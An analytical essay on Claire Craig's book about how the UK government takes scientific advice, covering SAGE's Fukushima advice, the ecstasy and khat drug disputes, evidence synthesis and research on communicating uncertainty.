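# Claire Craig's "How Does Government Listen to Scientists?"

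## The book, its author and the British system of science advice

*How Does Government Listen to Scientists?* (2018) is a book by Claire Craig, a British geophysicist and former civil servant. It is about how scientific advice reaches ministers and what helps them to hear it. Palgrave Macmillan published the e-book on 31 July 2018 and the paperback eleven days later. Both carry a copyright date of 2019, so citations differ on the year. The main text is 70 pages long.

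The short format was the publisher's idea. In October 2018 Palgrave Macmillan (2018) launched a series called Palgrave Policy Essentials with three titles: Craig's, one by Patrick Diamond on the remaking of Whitehall, and one by Simon Duke on Brexit and defence. Jemima Warren, the commissioning editor, said the idea came from a visit to the Foreign Office, where officials told her they had no library, little money and no time to read anything long.

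Craig's five chapters all have titles that begin with "How to". A summary in the Arabic-language journal *Hikama*, *كيف تستمع الحكومة للعلماء؟* (2021), gives an outline of each:

1. *How to Create the Conditions Where Science Can Help* is about getting experts from several disciplines to work together and to put their evidence into a form that ministers and the public can use. The examples include the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the Ebola outbreak of 2014.
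2. *How to Express Risk, Confidence and (Un)Certainty* covers the numbers, pictures and words with which scientists describe a risk that the government then has to manage.
3. *How to Think About the Future* deals with computer models and with methods for anticipating what may happen.
4. *How to Engage with Publics* covers the presentation of science to different audiences, lawyers among them, and the main ways in which scientists and the public meet.
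5. *How to Ensure That When a Minister Meets a Nobel Laureate...* (the rest of the long title is about both of them enjoying it) covers the meeting itself, and the people who set it up.

Craig wrote the book for ministers and officials, for scientists, and for the people who arrange exchanges between scientists and decision-makers, whom the publisher's description calls "brokers". Craig was a broker for much of her career, a role that public accounts of science advice rarely mention.

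Craig studied natural sciences at Cambridge, took a doctorate on the numerical modelling of convection in the Earth's mantle, which nobody can observe directly, and then did postdoctoral work in Texas. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Claire Craig*, Craig went on to work in business, as a strategy consultant at McKinsey and as head of the environment group at the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' body. Craig joined the civil service to run Foresight, a government programme of scientific studies on long-range questions. Its subjects included flood risk in 2080 and the future of computer trading in financial markets, according to The Queen's College, Oxford. Craig later worked in the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit and then became director of the Government Office for Science, the post that matters most for the book, under the chief scientific advisers John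 Beddington and Mark Walport.

By 2018 Craig had moved to the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, as Chief Science Policy Officer, and the Society's work on machine learning and data governance influenced the book's examples. From 2019 to 2025 she was Provost of The Queen's College, Oxford, the first woman in the post. Durham University's *Dr Claire Craig, CBE*, a profile from autumn 2026, describes the book as "a rapid account of her experiences in government", which seems right. Craig had sat in on the kind of exchange that most academic writers on science advice have to reconstruct from documents and interviews, but she had also run two of the institutions the book discusses. The book is therefore good evidence of how insiders think successful advice works, but weaker evidence that advice succeeds.

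### The machinery of advice

The central figure is the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA), who advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet and heads the Government Office for Science. Harold Wilson appointed the first GCSA, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in the 1960s. Dame Angela McLean has held the post since 2023. According to *Government chief scientific adviser*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the role is not defined in statute, unlike that of the chief medical officer. The GCSA reports to the Prime Minister and to the cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service, but cannot make either of them listen.

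So influence depends heavily on access. By the same account, the then GCSA David King saw the Prime Minister at least once a day for six weeks during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. No one scientist could cover nuclear engineering one month and virology the next, so the GCSA does not speak mainly from personal expertise. Beddington described the job as "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion."

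Below the GCSA, almost every government department has its own chief scientific adviser. In *Formal and informal science advice in emergencies*, Whitty and Collet-Fenson (2021) describe the typical adviser as a senior academic on secondment. One current example is Sir John Edmunds, an infectious disease modeller on secondment from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine to the FCDO, the UK's foreign ministry. The GCSA coordinates these advisers, who meet weekly.

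The government also has standing expert committees, more than 70 by the Institute for Government's count. Each covers one field, usually with an academic as chair and officials as the secretariat. They include the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation and the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the statutory body that advises ministers on the harms of drugs and how to classify them. In the first chapter, Craig discusses the council's dispute with the Home Secretary over ecstasy.

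Emergencies need a different arrangement because nobody knows beforehand which fields will matter. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no standing membership. When a crisis needs scientific advice across several departments, the GCSA convenes and chairs a group of experts suited to that crisis, from inside and outside government. The chief medical officer co-chairs if the emergency concerns health. Specialist sub-groups and the standing committees contribute their work. SAGE's conclusions then go to COBR, the government's emergency committee of ministers and officials, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The GCSA attends COBR when it needs scientific advice.

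ADMLC (2020), a British liaison committee on the modelling of atmospheric dispersion, lists the occasions on which SAGE was convened before the book appeared: pandemic flu in 2009, volcanic ash in 2010, Fukushima in 2011, floods and Ebola in 2014, and Zika in 2015. It also distinguishes SAGE from local advice cells, which have a similar purpose but a much smaller remit and support emergency services on the ground. Experts are not always recruited openly. The Institute for Government notes that after the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the GCSA had to rely on the smaller group of scientists with security clearance.

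SAGE is meant to give ministers one account of the science. Without it, each department might work from a different model. Whitty and Collet-Fenson defend the arrangement by arguing that leaving non-scientists to choose among several rival versions leads to chaos. Christopher Whitty is the chief medical officer and co-chaired SAGE in the Covid pandemic, so he is defending a system he helped run. They acknowledge that a single agreed version, though easier to use, is more exposed to groupthink, and they want it to include levels of confidence and any outlying opinion. An organisation chart cannot show how much of the specialists' doubt reaches ministers, and a good part of Craig's book is about this question.

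### What the preface argues

In the preface, Craig says that one of the book's two aims is to spread knowledge that some parts of government and science have had for years and others still lack. Craig offers two tests of success. It should no longer be possible for a minister to be surprised that a scientist is comprehensible, or for a scientist to think that science alone will settle a policy question.

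The minister's surprise is based on a real incident. In an article for the publisher with the same title as the book, Craig recalls a talk by Jane Lubchenco, a scientist who had served four years on President Obama's science team. Joe Biden, then vice-president, had told Lubchenco with some astonishment that he had understood every word. In Craig's experience, scientists too commonly arrive with low expectations of the minister, and then meet somebody well-intentioned, clever and interested.

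Craig ties this advice to a serious worry, which is that a row over a narrow point of science can suit both the minister and the scientist because it spares them a harder argument that neither much wants to have. Knowing each other better ought to make that argument harder to avoid, though two people who get on very well could also avoid it together.

The book's second aim is to bring in fields that writers on science advice usually leave out. Craig names futures thinking (structured work on how events might unfold), the study of narrative, public engagement and the behavioural sciences. Computer models now cover far more of social and physical life than they used to, and scholars are beginning to trace how stories shape what a society expects. Craig wrote the book partly because a newspaper used the Terminator to illustrate a sober Royal Society report on machine learning. Craig warns that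 both models and stories can be seductive, and that a society needs to be able to notice how it is using them.

If every discipline may be relevant and all knowledge is uncertain, the book's subject has no clear limits. Craig sets them through what the preface calls "the discipline of embodiment". A person, typically a minister or a mayor, eventually has to make a decision, and in government that person usually has to account for it in public. Craig keeps returning to what this person needs at that moment.

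Craig then points out that observation can only supply evidence about the past, while the decision concerns the future. The minister also feels the pain or pleasure of deciding straight away, long before anyone can see the results. Craig compares this to the White Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who lives backwards and so suffers before the injury. Evidence alone therefore never provides the answer. Somebody has to judge that what held in the past will continue to hold, and defend that judgement before events can prove it right.

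Craig focuses on a single decision-maker, though she knows that plenty of policy emerges from committees and bargaining, with no identifiable moment at which anybody chose. In her article for the publisher, she describes a person making a defined decision and adds that this is what they are doing, "or think they are doing". In the first chapter, she writes that ministers in Cabinet or in budget negotiations may trade one policy against a completely unrelated one, and that the people who worked on it, sometimes including the minister, may find it hard to see this happen. The single decision-maker is best taken as a device that keeps a huge subject within 70 pages. It fits an emergency such as Fukushima, where a Prime Minister wanted an answer within days, much better than it fits decades of climate policy.

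If advice is essentially an exchange between people, much of it depends on skill, for which Craig borrows the phrase "craft skill". This skill rests on personal relationships, empathy and a grasp of practical detail, as well as the curiosity and rigour expected of any scientist. People mostly learn a craft by practising it beside someone who already has it, which may be why, as Craig complains, each generation of scientists and policymakers has to learn the basics afresh. A short book probably can't break that cycle, but it can at least show newcomers that there is a skill to learn.

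In the least expected part of the preface, Craig writes that anyone who works between science and government must be willing "to be wrong in many ways". Advisers lose some accuracy as soon as they put a specialist concept into ordinary words, they will frame complex systems imperfectly, and they may misjudge when to raise an important choice. Craig argues that this is usually still better than leaving the science out. She cites Adair Turner, a former chair of the UK's Climate Change Committee, who said in a lecture at Cambridge in February 2013 that no perfectly true statement is useful and "any statement that is useful is not perfectly true".

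Taken literally, that is too strong, since "This water will make you ill" can be both true and useful. But it is a fair description of what happens when a specialist condenses a field into three sentences for a minister. It gives no guide to how much inaccuracy, or what kind, an adviser may accept. A case from Turner's own lecture shows why this matters. The announcement for the Centre for Science and Policy's *Public policy and the science base* mentions economics before the financial crisis as a science whose assumptions had limited relevance to the real world. Those assumptions were also simplifications that policymakers found useful.

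In *Watching the Watchers*, Sheila Jasanoff (2013), a Harvard scholar of science and technology, agrees that advisers can offer only educated guesses and reasoned judgements in difficult areas of policy, but asks who makes sure that they are accountable. Craig's preface has a good answer for scientists who fear being wrong, but less to offer the citizens who have to live with their mistakes.

Craig acknowledges that the book and its metaphors draw mainly on the natural and physical sciences, while holding that every form of academic knowledge may be relevant to a significant policy question. Policymakers in the UK tend to have an education closer to the humanities and social sciences, and Craig suspects that people have taken the links between policymakers and those disciplines for granted and so studied them less. Craig offers the references as starting points for further reading, not as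 a full survey of the literature.

### The honest broker

Craig draws on two American scholars for theory. She takes the idea of the honest broker from Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, along with a way of sorting situations by whether people disagree about facts or about values. Her concern with public reasoning, the open process by which a society and its government weigh evidence and values and justify decisions, most likely comes from Jasanoff.

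Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes four roles for an expert. The pure scientist stays out of policy. The science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred outcome. The honest broker sets out the range of options, and sometimes widens it, without promoting any of them. Pielke compares this role to a travel website that lists the available flights and leaves the choice to the traveller. Pielke does not object to open advocacy, but criticises a fifth figure, the stealth advocate, who presents a political preference as though it were a scientific finding.

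Craig and Pielke use "broker" differently. Craig's broker may offer no scientific advice at all and simply make sure that the right people meet to discuss the right question. Pielke thinks an individual can rarely be an honest broker, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he would leave the work to committees. His view supports the British practice of treating the GCSA as a conduit. SAGE, though, looks closer to Pielke's arbiter when it only tells COBR how large a risk is.

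In *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a review of Pielke's book for *American Scientist*, Jasanoff (2008) finds its account too simple. Jasanoff objects that the line between questions of fact and questions of value moves as knowledge grows. Burning carbon, for example, was once a matter of lifestyle, but climate science has changed that. Jasanoff also argues that experts may serve the public by narrowing the options, as the Warnock report did in 1984 when it set a 14-day limit on research on human embryos, a rule that British politicians could accept. And because scientists build values into their work when they choose what to measure and how, a seemingly neutral list of options may already reflect many value judgements. Jasanoff would prefer honest brokers of scientific alternatives, who disclose the limits of what they know.

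Craig does not choose between Pielke and Jasanoff. The first chapter starts from Pielke's two kinds of dispute and adds a third, in which people have not yet agreed which science is relevant. Craig's model for it is the quarrel over ecstasy. Adding this third kind moves Craig some way towards Jasanoff, because deciding which science counts already shapes the answer.

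## Agreeing on the question and assembling the evidence

### Fukushima, March 2011

The first chapter opens with the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 and left the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant without power to cool its reactors. The Prime Minister asked the GCSA, John Beddington, whether British nationals should leave Japan. Beddington called SAGE together and, by Craig's account, took about 48 hours to gather experts in fields including nuclear science, engineering, meteorology and medicine.

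*JB's advice about Fukushima* (Thomas, 2013), a post to a mailing list on system safety, reproduces the minutes of SAGE's first two meetings. SAGE first met on the afternoon of Sunday 13 March, with five people in a room in Whitehall and six on the telephone, besides the secretariat. They had no direct information from the Japanese authorities and were relying on international organisations and websites. They had to give COBR two scenarios, the most likely one and a "reasonable worst case", meaning a severe but plausible one. In the worst case, the cooling failed, a reactor vessel gave way, an explosion threw radioactive material up to 500 metres, and wind and rain brought some of it down on Tokyo. Even then, the group expected very little to reach the city, some 250 kilometres away, and thought that people there could shelter indoors while the plume passed. They knew of no evidence that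 a zone wider than the 30 kilometres used at Chernobyl would have spared people much harm from direct radiation. They agreed unanimously that British nationals did not need to leave the Tokyo area.

No single specialist could have produced that estimate. According to the Met Office's *10-years of radiological incident response developments since the Fukushima Daiichi accident*, nuclear regulators reported what the plant was releasing, the Met Office modelled where the air would carry it, and health modellers converted the concentrations into doses. *Fukushima* (Beddington, 2011), a set of slides for a talk that May, gives modelled doses for children who stayed outdoors for 48 hours. The dose in Tokyo was about 3 millisieverts, roughly what a person in Britain receives from natural sources in a year. The maximum dose 80 kilometres from the plant was just under 10 millisieverts.

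By Craig's account, SAGE's advice persuaded the Prime Minister that Britain need not evacuate its citizens from areas outside Japan's exclusion zone. This is true but incomplete, because the Foreign Office's public advice was much more cautious. On 17 March the Foreign Secretary, William Hague, gave Parliament the new travel advice, published as *The situation in Japan is of great concern* (Foreign Office, 2011). British nationals were to stay 80 kilometres from the plant, compared with 20 kilometres for the Japanese zone, and those in Tokyo and to the north of it "should consider leaving the area". The government chartered flights to Hong Kong, charging £600 a seat to anyone the tsunami had not directly affected, and began issuing iodine tablets. The next day's update, the Foreign Office's *Japan earthquake*, included the advice to consider leaving a few lines above Beddington's view that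 outside the Japanese zone there was "currently no real human health issue".

Beddington explained the change that afternoon in a telephone briefing for British residents. According to the notes in Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*, he said that the plant's spent fuel ponds had become a worry and justified a wider zone around it. He said people should consider leaving Tokyo because of disruption to transport and supplies, not because of radiation. However, the Foreign Office's own wording had put the nuclear plant first among its reasons. When COBR dropped the advice on 5 April, the department acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Breaking Travel News' *FCO lifts ban on travel to Tokyo*, that it had also considered the plant's potential to affect the capital.

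Wright (2011), in *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor*, offered a less comfortable explanation. He quoted an unnamed minister who said that Beddington had briefed the Cabinet on the Tuesday, and that within 24 hours things were already worse than his worst case. According to Wright, ministers then ordered the new travel advice themselves. One anonymous minister in a frightening week is thin evidence, but the minutes support part of the complaint. The worst case of 13 March covered the reactors but not the fuel ponds, which SAGE added at its second meeting. SAGE's conclusion about Tokyo did not change, and it was never fully tested because the worst case did not happen.

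Beddington held four of these calls, with questions from the audience, and the embassy published the transcripts. The ambassador, David Warren, told the Embassy of Japan in the UK (2011) that other embassies and the Japanese government had used them. On the 18 March call, someone asked why France was giving different advice, and Beddington replied that the French advice was "not based on science".

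That answer fits poorly with the first of the two lessons Craig draws from Fukushima, that the science does not determine the outcome. The French government could have accepted all of SAGE's numbers and still preferred its citizens to leave, much as the British government accepted them and told its own citizens to consider leaving. The travel advice illustrates Craig's lesson better than her own account does, because in her account the decision simply follows the scientific advice.

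The second lesson is that any significant policy question needs several disciplines. SAGE had several, but all were in the natural and technical sciences. The membership list in Beddington's slides consists of government departments, technical agencies and three independent experts on nuclear matters and radiation, with no social or behavioural scientist identified as such. De Saille and Matanle argue in their teaching case, *Fukushima*, that the disaster called for social scientists as well, because evacuation left people without jobs and damaged their health. Craig agrees that displacement and its mental health effects were huge, and that worry about radiation may have drawn attention away from them. In fairness to SAGE, COBR had asked about the risk to British nationals around Tokyo, a much smaller question.

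### Three kinds of politics

Craig distinguishes three types of politics by whether people agree on which science is relevant and whether they agree on the values at stake. Her example of what Pielke calls "Tornado politics", named for the situation of people who need to know whether a tornado is heading their way, is Fukushima. Decision-makers know they want scientific advice, few people take part in the decision, and hardly anyone disputes the values behind it at the time. In "Abortion politics", the science is fairly well established and the argument is about values, so more research will not end it. Craig tentatively adds a third type of her own, "Ecstasy politics".

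| Type | Agreement on the relevant science? | Agreement on values? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Yes | Yes, at least for the moment |
| Abortion | Yes | No, and the opposing positions are familiar |
| Ecstasy | No | No, and nobody has settled what the argument is about |

The test is useful mainly for spotting when a scientist has mistaken an abortion-type dispute for a tornado-type one and keeps bringing data to people who already have enough. In an ecstasy-type dispute, the adviser has to help everyone agree on the question before any evidence can be useful. Craig's scheme has no name for a fairly common kind of dispute, in which people share a goal but disagree about which science is relevant. For example, everyone may want children to read well, but some would ask neuroscientists and others would ask teachers.

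A dispute can also move from one box to another. Craig points out that decisions made in a crisis affect the slower politics that follows, citing Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power. She also suggests that Britain's response to Fukushima may have made Japanese investors more willing to invest in the new nuclear power station at Hinkley Point. That example looks mistaken, since Hinkley's investors were French and Chinese, while Japanese companies backed projects at other British sites.

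### Ecstasy and khat

Craig's account of the ecstasy dispute also needs correcting. She writes that the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs found the drug not harmful enough to justify controlling it, that the government announced it would classify the drug anyway, and that Professor David Nutt resigned from the Council in protest.

Ecstasy was already in Class A, the category with the heaviest penalties. The Council's news release of 11 February 2009, *ACMD review into the harms and classification of MDMA ('ecstasy')* (Home Office, 2009), recommended moving it down to Class B because its harms were closer to those of the drugs in that class. The government refused the same day, as Smith reported in *Europe*, an article for a drug-reform newsletter.

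Nutt stayed on as chair of the Council for another eight months, until the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, sacked him on 30 October. Corbyn (2009), in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*, reported that Nutt had given a lecture that week in which he called the risk of psychotic illness from smoking cannabis "relatively small". According to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*, Johnson told the Commons he had asked Nutt to resign because the role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy". Craig's version may come from that request. Two other members of the Council did resign in protest, as Corbyn (2009) reported in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*.

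These corrections change what the case is about. The Council and the government both wanted ecstasy controlled but disagreed about how severely. Johnson dismissed Nutt for criticising policy in public while holding an advisory post. That raises a question about the independence of advisers, which Craig's third type does not cover. Craig herself mentions deep-seated moral views about drugs, which make the dispute look much like Abortion politics. Craig's category may well be real, but ecstasy is an awkward example to name it after.

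The dismissal led to clearer rules. Jones, then an MP, noted on her website (*Scientific Advice and Government*, 2009) that within days a group of senior scientists had drawn up principles for the treatment of independent scientific advice. Beddington then led work on the government's own version, which appeared in 2010. In Craig's paraphrase, scientists should provide the best evidence and respect ministers' democratic authority to decide and to weigh factors other than the science, and ministers should listen to the evidence and explain the basis of their decisions. Craig does not mention that the published principles also leave advisers free to speak to the media and the public independently of the government, which is the part closest to Nutt's case.

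Craig sees the government's later decision on khat as an example of the principles working. Khat is a leaf that people chew as a mild stimulant. In Britain, most of its users have family ties to Somalia, Yemen or Ethiopia. The Council advised that khat was not harmful enough to justify classification. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, met the Council's chair and showed that she had understood the reasoning. In 2013 she decided to classify khat, but wrote to the chair to explain the other factors she had considered, such as co-operation between police forces in different countries. Craig thinks this approach better satisfied those who wanted the evidence heard.

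The Commons Home Affairs Committee objected in November 2013 that the decision did not rest on the evidence and urged the government to reverse it, but the ban went ahead. The committee was judging the basis for the decision, while Craig was judging the procedure, which May had followed. Telling the Council why it lost was better than letting it find out from the newspapers that it had. But the principles, at least as Craig summarises them, only require a minister to give reasons, and nobody has to check whether those reasons are good. The Council had to set out its evidence on harm in a report that anyone could challenge, whereas a letter was enough for a claim about international policing.

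### Where the system ends

Craig argues that such disputes are often implicitly about how to define the system. If the system is the human body, the relevant experts on khat are pharmacologists and doctors, and the Council's advice more or less settles the matter. If it includes the user's family and community, social scientists and the relatives of people who chew khat all day also have something to add. If it extends to international policing, police forces get a say and the harm to any one user hardly counts. Whoever sets the boundary therefore largely decides who will be heard, often without anyone noticing that a decision has been made.

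The same thing happened on a small scale at Fukushima. SAGE defined the system as a set of reactors in its first worst case and added the ponds in its second. The choice of boundary mattered even though everyone involved agreed on the values and broadly on the science.

Scientists tend to set the boundary by what their discipline can model. Craig's main example is global average surface temperature, which became a key output of climate models because of how the atmospheric sciences developed and the observations and physical theories available to them. Nobody chose it to inform government decisions, and it is a poor guide for most decision-makers, since most powers to act are regional, national or local. A mayor deciding how large to build storm drains needs to know about rainfall over one city. Craig recalls the old joke that physicists can model anything so long as it is spherical and in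 a vacuum, and regards economists' assumptions of equilibrium and perfect information as a milder case of the same habit.

This criticism of the global average is a little harsh. Governments negotiating a worldwide limit on warming need a single shared number, and the global average has worked reasonably well for that purpose. Problems arise when people use a measure to answer a question it doesn't suit.

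This problem has no easy remedy, because widening the system usually makes the answer vaguer. Decision-makers and advisers often have to choose between a reasonably certain answer to part of the question and a very uncertain answer to a better question. Craig gives no rule for choosing, but she asks scientists to be more explicit about how and why they have defined their system, which would at least let a minister see what they have left out.

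### Putting the evidence together

Once people have agreed on a question, somebody has to find out what is already known about it. Evidence synthesis is an authoritative, accessible account of the best available knowledge on a policy question. Tasker, Dillon and Craig (2025), in *How to Do Evidence Synthesis*, break the work within one discipline into three steps:

1. Identify the policy issue and the evidence it requires.
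2. Survey everything the discipline has to offer, weigh it, and select what is best and most relevant.
3. Report the result in language that policymakers can use, including where researchers agree, where they disagree, and what nobody knows.

For a question that crosses disciplines, the team first lists all the fields that might bear on it, takes each through these steps, and then combines the results. It may then also have to explain how researchers in each field establish what they know, so that a minister does not simply trust the field with the most statistics. The first step is harder than it looks. Tasker and colleagues remark that researchers rarely know what policymakers want to know, as opposed to what researchers think policymakers ought to know.

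The Royal Society and the Academy of Medical Sciences have set out four principles for doing this well. Craig was one of nine authors of the 2018 article in *Nature* that presented them. As the Royal Society's *Principles* explains them, a good synthesis is:

- inclusive, in that it involves policymakers from the design of the question onwards and considers many types of evidence;
- rigorous, in that it uses the fullest body of evidence feasible, tries to minimise bias and goes through independent review;
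- transparent about its methods, its gaps and disagreements, and the interests of the people who wrote it;
- accessible, which means in plain language, free online and ready in time.

The last of these is in tension with the second. SAGE produced its first advice on Fukushima within two days of the earthquake, which left no time for outside review, while the reports of the UN's climate panel take thousands of experts several years. Tasker and colleagues think the same principles apply at any scale, even to a single expert in a room with people about to make a decision. That expert can offer a very imperfect summary on the spot or let them decide without one.

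The Oxford Martin Restatements are a slower kind of synthesis. Each one lists numbered statements about a disputed subject and grades the strength of the evidence for each statement. Adlen (2019), in *Badgers, bees, beams, floods, and hormones*, describes one on chemicals that disrupt hormones in wildlife. There is strong evidence that industrial chemicals called PCBs have caused severe declines in the fertility of some killer whale populations, but there are hardly any data on the combined effect of many hormone-disrupting chemicals. The restatements contain nothing new to specialists and recommend no policy, yet Adlen, who manages the series, reports that senior civil servants have asked for them and ministers have cited them in Parliament.

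Tasker and colleagues wanted to know whether scholars in the humanities could do the same. They ran two projects on what stories can contribute to policy, one about nuclear war and the other about the future uses of space. The nuclear project had little time or money. Its advisory board commissioned ten papers of no more than 1,500 words, each on one area of literature, and gave the writers a summary of interviews with seven practitioners. Researchers and practitioners then used the papers as the starting point for a workshop. The space project commissioned seven papers of 7,000 to 8,000 words and gave the writers a training session, since most had never heard of evidence synthesis. One paper treated science fiction as evidence for policy on terraforming, which means making other planets habitable. The final report was a synthesis of the seven papers, the workshop and close readings of particular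 stories.

The scholars had trouble keeping their own politics out of the syntheses. Tasker and colleagues imagine a literary scholar who has to summarise the economic ideas in fiction and give equal treatment to Edward Bellamy's socialist utopia and Ayn Rand's novels. They accept that a synthesis from one declared point of view can still be useful, though it covers less of the evidence. Neither project had independent peer review, only quality checks by its advisory board, so both fell somewhat short of the second principle. The main effect the article reports is a long discussion of different ways to understand the governance of space. The projects show that humanities scholars can produce a synthesis on commission, but they are much weaker evidence that reading one would change a policymaker's decisions.

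Universities give academics little reason to synthesise evidence for outsiders. Originality was one of three criteria in the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, which grades British university research, and many academics do not regard a synthesis as new knowledge. Reports written for outsiders also seldom suit journals, and the grant for the nuclear project did not cover turning its papers into articles. Tasker and colleagues add that the pressure to present every paper as ground-breaking does harm outside the university, because people conclude that the earlier evidence must have been unsound.

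In an emergency, the government may not have time to commission a synthesis and may have to rely on what particular scientists already know, but those scientists will not always be available. Sue Ion, who joined SAGE's first meeting about Fukushima by telephone, warned MPs that many of the British experts who advised in 2011 had since retired, according to WiredGov's *Government must ensure enough experts to advise during emergencies* (2017).

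## Conveying uncertainty, thinking about the future and hearing the public

### Numbers, pictures and words

The book's second chapter is based on a division of labour. According to *كيف تستمع الحكومة للعلماء؟*, the summary in *Hikama*, scientists identify risks and assess the options for managing them, while the government manages them. This is sensible, since ministers have to answer for the result, but people who did not do the science must then act on it. They need to know both what the scientists found and how sure the scientists are, and the degree of certainty is easily lost when findings are passed on.

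Britain's best-known case of lost warnings about uncertainty involved intelligence rather than science. In September 2002 the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no such weapons after the invasion. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) recount in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* that the secret assessments behind the dossier warned how limited the intelligence was. An official review in 2004 found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the published version had omitted those warnings or not made them clear enough.

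Van der Bles and colleagues separate direct uncertainty, which is doubt about a fact or number, from indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the evidence behind it. Their example is a coin that someone has tossed and covered. The chance of heads is a half, which expresses the direct uncertainty. But if the coin came from a known trickster, it may have two heads, and that suspicion is much harder to quantify.

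Craig discusses numbers, pictures and words as ways to convey uncertainty. Words are the riskiest if nobody has agreed what they mean. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent, but readers tend to take it to mean 65 to 75 per cent. A graph can show the whole range of possibilities at once, but only to someone who knows how to read it. Numbers are exact, so they can look more certain than they are unless they come with a range.

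Many scientists and officials fear that admitting doubt will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing an estimate, for instance that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and some also saw a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Across their four online experiments, with 4,249 participants, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 of a standard deviation and the sentence by 0.55. The range made almost no difference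 to trust in the people who had produced the number.

The same team then ran a trial in a story about unemployment on the live BBC News website. Among the 1,531 readers who answered the questions, those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as those who saw only "3.9%".

Later work mostly agrees. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid pandemic. Adding a range to a hospitalisation rate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, while adding a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range had no significant effect on trust, even when the number was a forecast of deaths. Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in either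 study, although some advocates of openness had hoped it would. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 showed no effect.

The experiments don't quite show that advisers should always prefer numbers to words. Readers learned from the tested sentence that the figure might be wrong, but not by how much, so the sentence may have done badly because it was vague rather than because it used words.

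The kind of uncertainty matters too. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, whereas reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect. A body like SAGE ought to report outlying opinions, but may lose a little credibility by doing so. Admitting uncertainty may still protect trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, by two Canadian government researchers (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), describes an experiment in which people read that a Covid vaccine was less effective than a government representative had said. Trust fell less among those whom the representative had originally told that the figure was uncertain.

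Nearly all these participants were members of the public reading a few lines of text. A minister can ask follow-up questions, and Craig thinks the minister really wants to know "Are you sure? Are you sure you're sure?" Advisers can answer the first question with a range. The second is about indirect uncertainty, and advisers find it hardest to answer.

### The reasonable worst case

Craig says the experts advising on Fukushima struggled with how to summarise their confidence in the evidence, and decided to describe a reasonable worst case and its risks.

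This was a clever choice for the question they faced, because they didn't have to estimate probabilities that nobody could have estimated well. If people in Tokyo would be reasonably safe even in the worst plausible accident, it hardly matters whether its chance is 2 per cent or 20. The method depends on having found the worst plausible accident, so leaving out the fuel ponds at first was a serious gap. It also requires that the possible outcomes lie on a single scale of severity, so that whatever is safe in the worst case is also safe in milder ones.

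Planning for a pandemic doesn't meet that second condition. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a statutory inquiry chaired by the former judge Baroness Hallett, examined how the government had used reasonable worst cases before 2020. Hallett (2024) explains in *Module 1 report* that the national risk assessments contained only two such scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 version, pandemic influenza would kill 820,000 people and make half the population ill, while a new infectious disease other than influenza would kill 200 and make 2,000 ill. Nobody had planned for a new disease that was not influenza but spread like it.

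In 2013 an expert committee advised the Department of Health that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that "no estimate of likelihood or impact" beyond that was possible. The department then arrived at the figure of 200 by basing its scenario solely on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. The trust experiments suggest that readers may remain confident in a number even when the experts would not endorse it.

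Officials intended the scenarios as aids to planning, not as predictions, but a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had already warned that people might confuse the two. When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in 2018, a note in his first-day briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 per cent a year and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000, in the same sentence. The first figure came from counting three pandemics in the twentieth century and the second was for an exceptionally severe pandemic, but a busy reader could easily have concluded that there was a 3 per cent chance of 750,000 deaths.

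Hallett also found that the influenza scenario left out measures to stop the disease from spreading, because their effect would depend on the virus. That was a defensible way to describe a worst case, but it encouraged planners to treat mass illness as inevitable and prepare to cope with it. The scenario for other new diseases assumed instead that basic contact tracing would control an outbreak. So neither scenario gave anyone a reason to build a large-scale contact tracing system.

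This history makes Craig's division of labour look less clear. Mark Walport, then the GCSA, wrote to the Prime Minister in October 2013 that the risk assessment should do more to drive thinking about prevention. He raised the point twice more in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". Walport had identified a weakness in how the government managed risk, a task that Craig's scheme assigns to the government.

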